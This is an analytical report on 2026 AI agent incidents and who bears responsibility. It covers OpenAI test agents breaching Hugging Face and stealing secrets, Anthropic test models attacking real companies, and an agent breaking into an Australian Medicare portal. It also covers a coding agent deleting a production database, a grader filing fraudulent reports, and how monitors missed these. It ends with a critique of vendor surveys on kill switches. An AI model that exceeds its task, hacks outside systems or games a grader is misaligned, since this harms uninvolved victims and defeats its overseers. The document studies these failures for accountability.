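On 11 July, agents began extracting confidential data from Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

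At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. This can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. Much of the activity had already died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

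Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. It had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The following day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

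In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own servers six days earlier. The statement also left out all three earlier warnings, though OpenAI may not yet have connected them.

### Was the AI too fast to stop?

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
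|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the package server | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests | 4 before |
| 11 July | The intrusion begins | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 2 after |
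| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its involvement | 10 after |

The starting date is debatable. According to Recorded Future, Hugging Face's reconstruction covers actions from 9 July onwards. Counting from that date would shorten each warning period by two days and lengthen the delay in detection by two days, but the overall pattern would stay the same.

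Speed did matter at Hugging Face. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines on a Saturday night, within 13 hours of first running a command on one server. A company that learns of an attack only after it has begun may have very little time to react.

OpenAI had weeks to act, and people could have passed on the May observation or ended the run on 27 June without having to react as fast as a machine. That doesn't prove either step would have worked. OpenAI halted the tests on 5 July, but the agents got round its repairs within hours of the restart, and an earlier halt might have failed in the same way.

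The events of 19 July are a closer test of whether people can react in time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets (stored passwords and keys) from one of OpenAI's cloud services. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The agents moved quickly, but staff had more than two and a half hours after the alert when pausing the runs before investigating could have prevented that theft.

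OpenAI says that the monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. A monitor would still plausibly have caught something, because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued.

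All this looks much more like an assignment gap than a foresight gap. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may well have surprised OpenAI, but it had trained the model to be persistent, and its staff had seen the messages. OpenAI also acknowledges that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by an unintended route, occurs in every leading model.

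### What Anscombe got wrong

Anscombe's verdict that the breach was a human failing survives OpenAI's report, but parts of his account don't.

The forgotten file he mentioned seems to have prompted the first note on the message board. It belonged to a training run on 12 May, which was two months before the intrusion and had nothing to do with ExploitGym. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July were stuck on tasks that were hard or impossible, and supplying a missing file would not have helped them.

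The alert of 27 June led responders straight to the message board, although Anscombe and Forrester both wrote as if the agents had set off no alarms. If no alarm had sounded, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed the monitoring. But people received a warning, understood a good part of it and let the run continue, so more of the responsibility falls on them.

Anscombe's complaint that nobody had fully defined the acceptable methods is also only partly right. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't tell whether it also ruled out attacking other companies. But the agents broke the rule they did have about methods, which suggests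 that clearer instructions alone would not have been enough.

The measures Anscombe called new guardrails in the July restart were mostly repairs to the package server. The work that resumed on 7 July was testing, and the training runs in which the message board first appeared had taken place in May and June.

### What Hugging Face's weaknesses contributed

Hugging Face bore some of the blame. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traced the intrusion to two flaws in how it processed datasets that users upload. The company also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that this had not been true on the weekend in question. A later technical timeline revealed a shared credential with full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Some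 Hugging Face users had also left their login tokens where anyone could find them.

OpenAI had made a similar mistake by giving many of its research agents one shared login for the package server. At both companies, least privilege would have limited how far the agents could go.

These weaknesses help explain how much the agents reached, but not why they were there. A court might consider the weaknesses when dividing the loss. Hugging Face had no say in the test and no warning of it, and it discovered the intrusion with its own tools before OpenAI knew about it.

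Safeguards on leading commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's response. They blocked its requests to analyse the attack logs because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it had to use GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, but the safeguards were of the same general kind as those OpenAI had removed for its test.

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources to build cyber defences and for the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

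### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, which OpenAI said had significantly set back its research.

Several of OpenAI's changes are technical. The company is isolating risky test environments more strictly and cutting their access to the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during training and testing whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is also training its models to report a broken task and stop safely.

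The most serious alerts from these monitors now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the most important change for responsibility because staff now need evidence to continue a run after such an alert. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule also protects the person on call, who no longer has to justify interrupting an expensive experiment on partial evidence.

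The rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the report. The June alert came from a network security tool, not from a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning, so the rule might not apply if the same thing happened again. A rule about pausing also wouldn't have prevented the decision on 7 July to start again.

OpenAI promises clearer "decision rights", meaning it will decide in advance who may pause a run, who approves a restart and who tells the victims. This remedy most directly addresses what went wrong in July. But OpenAI has not said publicly which roles will hold these powers, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the right person used them in a future incident.

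### What outside investigators could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the independent investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when the first batches of data proved incomplete. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

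OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They looked at how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the team's Redwood member, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies among the subjects out of scope. The team also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out.

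The investigation therefore can't independently confirm most of the important decisions. Outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn what the internal team reported in May, why staff let the run continue in June and who approved the restart. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they damage it, and Hugging Face's records support the dates of the intrusion. The omissions deserve more suspicion, since OpenAI had reasons to leave out names and motives, including to protect itself in court.

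The terms may also have affected what METR published. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report points out. METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions.

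Because the team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring system, correcting OpenAI's statement in July that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on 8 July and passed.

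### "Rogue AI", "civilizations" or human error

After the August reports came out, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read post, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) notes that neither report uses the word "civilizations". Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* quotes Patel's description of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" as an example of the excitable reaction online. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), the image caught on because people could understand it and because language models produce English, which made their message board look eerily like people talking.

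Critics thought this language helped OpenAI avoid responsibility. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* argues that word choices can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the same criticism of the older phrase "rogue AI". In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that attributing autonomy or intent to the models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look extremely powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues on a university page that treating the agents like people shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny.

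Khlaaf makes a good point about incentives. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which reads more like promotion than an apology for breaking into another company. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the statement was a PR announcement first and an admission second. But Khlaaf goes too far in saying that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. Better monitoring would probably have caught it earlier, but even a careful engineer might not have been able to guard against the unknown flaws in the package server.

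Others worried about the opposite mistake. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of what the models had done. The evidence partly supports this view. METR found hundreds of agents dividing up work and reaching milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, though it warned that its own AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. A company that blames the whole incident on sloppy configuration may keep trusting a sandbox that a capable agent can escape.

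The agents took steps that no person had ordered or foreseen in detail, but that doesn't excuse the people who created the conditions for those steps and carried on after three warnings. The term "rogue AI" describes only what the agents did, and leaves the blame with software, which can't be held responsible. "Civilizations" goes further, because it makes the agents sound like a foreign power that OpenAI happened to encounter, when OpenAI had built them, trained them and started them running.

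In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report. That style has the advantage of requiring a list of decisions in order. Haldar also calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, meaning that the set-up around the model mattered more than the model's goals. "Human error" can mislead as much as the grander phrases if it suggests one slip by one person. The most obvious person to blame would be whoever was on call on 27 June. That person gave bad advice but did not choose the impossible tasks, leave the monitors off or approve the restart, and OpenAI had no clear rule at the time about when to stop a run.

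## Other incidents and who took the blame

OpenAI trained the agents that entered Hugging Face, set their task and ran them on its own machines, so it had few others to share the blame with. Most companies that use agents could share it with more parties, because they rent the model from one firm and storage from another, and their agents read messages from strangers. Five more cases from 2026 help test whether the blame falls on whoever could have prevented the harm.

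### Whose purpose the agent served

An agent exceeds its task when it pursues the job it was given by means that nobody authorised. No criminal is involved, so the deployer is usually the first to be asked for an explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to a small example in the week after Black Hat. Someone's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had approved neither step. Treating the user as a criminal would be harsh, but the user did choose to use the assistant, while the customer who lost a place had no say. The gym also has to explain why its system let one customer's software interfere with another customer's booking.

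Attackers can also mislead or hijack someone else's agent. If someone had forged the courier's email about the overturned lorry, that person would be the first to answer for the marketplace's $40,000. The marketplace would still have to explain why one unverified email was enough to release so much money, and the developer might have to explain why its model was so easy to fool.

A criminal could instead use his own agent to send the marketplace thousands of false complaints about broken lamps. He is then the deployer, and the case is close to ordinary fraud. The developer's responsibility depends mainly on whether it had reasonable safeguards against misuse and acted on signs of it.

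Victims often can't tell these situations apart at first. Hugging Face called in the FBI before anyone there knew that the intruder was another company's experiment. The best evidence is usually in the records of whoever ran the agent, who may have good reasons to keep quiet.

### Tests that reached strangers' systems

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic published a similar admission. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. Across six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

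The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models, supplied the environment. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models could therefore reach the internet without having to escape from anything, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

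In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the web domain of a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Typing the invented name into a browser beforehand could probably have revealed the clash. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued anyway.

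Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. The model had noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then took the date on the machines, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

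Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits the research model's run, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after identifying a real target. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior".

"Misconfiguration" also leaves open whose mistake it was. Neither company knew that the machines were online, and Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It looks as if responsibility for checking was not clearly assigned, and each company may have thought that the other had done it. No attacker misled the models, but the testers operating them contributed to the problem by accidentally giving them false information.

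The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare website was supposed to be researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

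OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an article on the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny, the model reached four Australian government systems in total.

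OpenAI can claim somewhat more plausibly to have been surprised here than in the Hugging Face case, where testers had asked the model to hack something. Few people would expect a question about health statistics to lead to hacking. The claim is still not very good, because OpenAI's staff had seen other agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and the company chose to run this one without the usual safeguards.

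### How long the victims waited

Services Australia did not notice the break-in. OpenAI's security team, reviewing past training and test runs, had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the agency 29 days after that. About halfway through those 29 days, OpenAI published its long technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am on 10 September to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The email accurately said it was about a "security vulnerability", but that wording made it resemble the tips that outside researchers send. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The agency was also slow, but OpenAI could have asked for a named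 official or telephoned.

OpenAI says it waited so that it could give the agencies a detailed account after it finished investigating. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny. Taking a few days to check is reasonable because a wrong or vague warning wastes the victim's time, but four weeks is hard to defend when the victim's server still has the flaw and only OpenAI knows that somebody has exploited it.

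Anthropic was much quicker to notify victims once it knew. It identified all three incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. But it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure and took three to four months to discover the earliest incidents, so those victims may have waited about as long as Services Australia did. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its statement had not noticed anything.

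### The nine-second deletion

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent the company was using deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on, with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. The agent was made by Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane wrote in a post about the incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that some of his customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

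The agent had found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised would allow this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The backups were on the same volume, and Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting both. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, so any useful precaution had to be in place beforehand.

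Crane blamed his suppliers more than the model, though he had a reason to look for fault outside his own company. He accused the industry of marketing AI safety "faster than it ships it". Anscombe made a similar complaint, but Crane is a customer with no security product to sell. His case against Railway is stronger. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers. A supplier that invites agents onto its platform should expect one to send a mistaken command, and Railway could easily have added a confirmation step.

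Crane's company could also have acted differently. It left a powerful token where the agent could find it and seems to have had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Least privilege would have confined the mistake to the testing environment where the agent was meant to be working.

The complaint about Cursor is harder to judge. According to Crane's subtitle, the agent "Confessed in Writing", but that confession is only more model output. The Verge advised caution for much the same reason.

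### Binance's own tool in criminal hands

On 29 October thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story based on Binance's initial report, describes months of preparation. In June an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found out, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team that looked after its wallets. In September another engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist and downloaded malicious code.

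AI became involved on 20 October, when the attackers used the engineer's compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. It is unclear from the story whether they fed the tool misleading text or used its existing access. Binance had decided what the tool could reach in either case, but if misleading text caused the model to act as it did, the model's developer might share some responsibility. If the tool could reach those machines for anyone who logged in, the fault would lie mainly with whoever at Binance had set its permissions.

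The thieves should be held responsible first. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea has rejected the accusation, so nobody is likely to recover the money through a court. Investigators have long faced this kind of accountability gap, in which they can name a culprit but can't make it pay. Binance is the only party its customers can pursue.

Binance was also unprepared to stop the theft. An internal alert went off, but suspending withdrawals could not block every transfer, and staff had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations while the theft continued. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A revocation procedure tested in advance might have saved much of the money, whoever was behind the theft.

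### The cases side by side

The table includes one more case from OpenAI's list of incidents. On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, under test at OpenAI, found publicly available details of a funded cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment to complete its task. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission, then treated the money as "effectively abandoned".

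| | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal | Cryptocurrency wallet | PocketOS | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Agents exceeded their task, partly because testers misinformed them | Agent exceeded its task | Agent exceeded its task | Agent exceeded its task | Criminals hijacked the victim's tool |
| Who set the task | Anthropic, with Irregular's scenarios | OpenAI | OpenAI | PocketOS | The thieves |
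| Who granted the access | Anthropic and Irregular, by mistake | Nobody; the agent used a flaw in the server | Nobody; the agent found the wallet's details | PocketOS, through a token whose powers it had misjudged | Binance gave the tool its access |
| Who noticed | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, in September | PocketOS | Binance |
| Delay before victims heard | Three to four months for the earliest | 83 days | About 16 weeks until OpenAI published the case | PocketOS was itself the first victim | Initial report after five days |
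| Who accepted responsibility | Anthropic, for the repairs | OpenAI apologised | OpenAI disclosed the case | Crane mostly blamed his suppliers | Binance apologised |
| Who bore the cost | The three organisations, at least at first | Australian taxpayers, for the response | Probably the wallet's owner | PocketOS and its customers | Binance, which is repaying customers |

### Apologies and payments

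Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, reviewers look for the causes of a failure without punishing individuals, so that staff will admit their mistakes. This is a good way to find out what went wrong, but it doesn't settle what the company whose database Claude entered is owed. Anthropic promised to help the victims repair the damage. Its statement does not mention compensation, and the phrase "as if" leaves open how much of the fault was Irregular's.

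OpenAI went further in its wording, but perhaps less far in substance. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that OpenAI's models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and apologises for that and for the company's response. It describes one way OpenAI intends to "take accountability", which is to help Australia develop practical approaches to identifying and disclosing such incidents. Australia may well find the help useful, but this is a fairly mild consequence for OpenAI, since it gives the company a part in designing the rules.

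Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

Australian ministers were less open about the government's part in the incident. They published the recommendations of a rapid review but withheld the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that Services Australia, whose website had the flaw, was one of the agencies that carried out the review. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report made clear that the country had "really good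 cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders can't check that claim, and it seems at odds with the fact that a public server ran a stranger's commands without a password.

Binance made the clearest financial commitment, although criminals had caused the loss. It apologised, froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets and said it was repaying every customer who lost funds. Even if it recovers everything it froze, it will be about $3.45 billion short.

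The relationship between the parties may explain this better than fault does. Binance was careless in places, but it was also the target of a long criminal campaign, whereas nobody attacked Anthropic or OpenAI before their models broke into other people's systems. Binance's customers, however, had entrusted it with their money and would leave if it refused to repay them. The organisations that Claude entered had no part in the test and no accounts they could close. PocketOS did have paying customers, but it is a small company that had just lost its own data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped to restore that data. This help fell short of admitting fault. Five cases can't establish a rule, but they give people with no ties to a company little reason to count on it to pay voluntarily.

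### How much depends on voluntary disclosure

By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents in which a model did something its developers had not authorised and would not have wanted. Forlini reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The latest four all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

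OpenAI marked two of these four as critical. In one, an agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader, a second model that scores the first one's work, did not consistently flag this behaviour. In the other, an agent looking up public data went on to change live systems. In a separate case on the page, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI had been relying partly on such models to catch misconduct, which may help explain why so much of it went unseen for months.

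OpenAI deserves some credit for the page, which is more than most companies offer, but it chooses what goes on it and when. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Ten days later, OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework. Forlini (2026) covered them in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The timing doesn't prove that press coverage forced OpenAI to release the reports, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure works better when someone else might publish first. California has since alleged 80 incidents in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

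Some failures would have become public even if nobody had chosen to disclose them. PocketOS could hardly have hidden a 30-hour outage from firms that were trying to rent out cars, and Binance could not have hidden a missing $6.3 billion. But the victims of the Medicare break-in and of at least two of the three break-ins in Anthropic's tests learned of them only because the developer looked through its records and chose to tell them. If the developer had not told Services Australia, the agency might still be running the flawed server.

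The Australian review recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Such a duty would have helped with the last 29 days of the Medicare delay, when OpenAI knew about the incident and the agency didn't. It wouldn't have helped with the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't yet know, unless it also required developers to search their records. Without that requirement, companies could benefit from not looking for incidents they would have to report.

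The same problem distorts the comparison between these cases. Each is known only because it was detected and disclosed, so failures that are easy to notice and companies that disclose them are probably over-represented. OpenAI and Anthropic look bad partly because they kept transcripts, searched them and published some of what they found. Developers that have published nothing may have safer models or may never have checked.

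Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Six of 141,006 were bad, or about one in 23,500. But that rate comes from one company's hacking tests, includes only the bad runs that reviewers identified and depends heavily on a mistake about internet access, so it can't be applied to refund agents or coding assistants. A small firm whose agent copies a client's files may have no transcripts to search, and the client has no reason to ask for any.

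## Surveys and measurements of whether controls lag behind adoption

Anscombe claims that organisations adopt AI faster than they control it. Testing this requires measurements of both adoption and controls over time, but many of the figures that circulated around Black Hat came from surveys that checked only once whether companies had controls such as a kill switch. Such a survey may show that most companies lack a kill switch, but it can't show whether controls are catching up with adoption, keeping pace with it or falling behind. Companies that sell the missing controls paid for several of these surveys.

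### Kiteworks' count of kill switches

The most prominent numbers in conference week came from Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), published on 29 July. Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling how organisations exchange sensitive data, surveyed 459 security, compliance and IT professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Half were in the EU and UK, and most worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Kiteworks reported that 74% of organisations lacked purpose binding, its term for restricting AI agents to authorised tasks and data, and that 79% had no kill switch.

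*15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (Freestone, 2026), published by TechRepublic on 6 August, highlighted a Kiteworks survey's finding that no control for containing AI was in use at more than 31% of organisations. Tim Freestone is Kiteworks' chief strategy officer, according to *Visibility Isn’t Control*, a TechBullion interview about an earlier Kiteworks report, so his article is publicity for his own company's survey. *Black Hat 2026 Trends* (Bellamkonda, 2026), a note for chief information officers from the research firm Info-Tech, repeated the finding without questioning it.

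Kiteworks' report gives inconsistent figures for kill switches. The share without one is 79% in the text but 70% in the tables. A note beside one chart may explain part of the difference. It defines a kill switch as a formal, documented ability to stop an agent and says Kiteworks measured automated termination separately, so the 79% may be the share without automated termination. Kiteworks doesn't say so, however, and compares both figures with the same earlier one. The report also gives the highest adoption rate for any containment control as 31% in one place and 35% in another.

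The incident figures are also inconsistent. In a highlighted box, 80% is the share of organisations that had an AI-related security incident in the past year, but in the text it is the share that had a security incident of any kind. Only 64% of respondents had deployed AI, and 64% of those reported an AI-specific incident, or about 41% of the sample.

Kiteworks acknowledges that more organisations claimed to forward logs of AI activity to a central system (33%) than claimed to produce such logs at all (29%). It suspects that some respondents described their policy or intentions instead of what their systems did. If so, they may have answered other questions in the same way. Kiteworks also says in a disclaimer that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the report.

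A bigger problem is that, unless Kiteworks notes otherwise, its percentages cover all 459 respondents, including the 36% whose organisations had not deployed AI. A company with no agents doesn't need a switch to stop them, so counting it among the companies that lack one makes the lag look worse.

### Why a missed forecast doesn't show a wider gap

Kiteworks compared these results with what it called forecasts that 63% of companies would lack purpose limits and 60% would lack kill switches, and concluded that the gap had "widened, not narrowed". But a missed forecast can't show that the gap widened, because the forecast may have been too optimistic. For example, if 85% of companies had lacked purpose limits in 2025 and 74% did in 2026, the gap would have shrunk by 11 points even though the result was 11 points above the 63% forecast.

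The 63% and 60% figures are survey results, not forecasts. They come from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), for which the company surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025. Kiteworks projected that only about 24–36% would still lack purpose limits at the end of 2026, and about 26–36% would still lack kill switches. These projections were much lower than the figures Kiteworks later quoted as forecasts, and they were for a date that was still months away when it ran the second survey.

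This correction helps Kiteworks somewhat, because comparing two surveys is a better test than comparing a survey with a guess. If both samples had been random, chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point rise. But the two groups of respondents seem to have been rather different. Only 4% reported no AI use in the first survey, whereas 36% had not deployed AI in the second. Companies can't have given up AI on that scale in six months, so the sample or the question must have changed. Adding companies without AI raises the share that lacks a kill switch, even if every AI user has kept the same controls.

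One rough correction is to assume that only organisations using AI have these controls, and to leave the others out.

| Share lacking the control | Late 2025, all respondents | Spring 2026, all respondents | Late 2025, AI users only | Spring 2026, AI users only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | 63% | 74% | 61% | 59% |
| Kill switch (Kiteworks' tables) | 60% | 70% | 58% | 53% |
| Kill switch (Kiteworks' text) | 60% | 79% | 58% | 67% |

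When non-users are excluded, the gap narrows slightly in two of the three rows. These estimates are too crude to prove that it narrowed, but they show that Kiteworks' data can't establish that it widened. Other changes between the surveys are also hard to believe, because companies don't usually drop half their safeguards in six months. The share of organisations with human review of AI fell from 59% to 30%, and the share without tamper-evident audit trails rose from 33% to 67%.

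Testing Anscombe's claim properly would require asking the same companies, at least twice, how many agents they run, how many of those their staff can stop, and when staff last tried. If a company went from 10 agents to 100, and the number it could stop rose from 5 to 40, the share it could stop would have fallen from 50% to 40%. Controls would have lagged behind adoption, even though the company could stop eight times as many agents as before.

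In the 2025 report, 81% of organisations just starting with AI lacked purpose limits and 79% lacked a kill switch, while Kiteworks found that the heaviest users governed their AI best. This indirectly suggests that many companies adopt AI first and add controls later, which fits Anscombe's description but not a gap that keeps growing. Alternatively, companies with bigger budgets may simply use more AI and have more controls.

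### Tracing the 90% and the 85%

*Hugging Face’s AI Security Team Couldn’t Use AI to Investigate* (Callahan, 2026), a July article on the news site Forkast, reported that 90% of organisations had unmonitored agents in production and 85% had no formal accountability for what agents did. It credited both figures to a survey of 750 technology leaders by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. If correct, these figures would be more damaging than the previous ones, and the 85% would directly measure the assignment gap.

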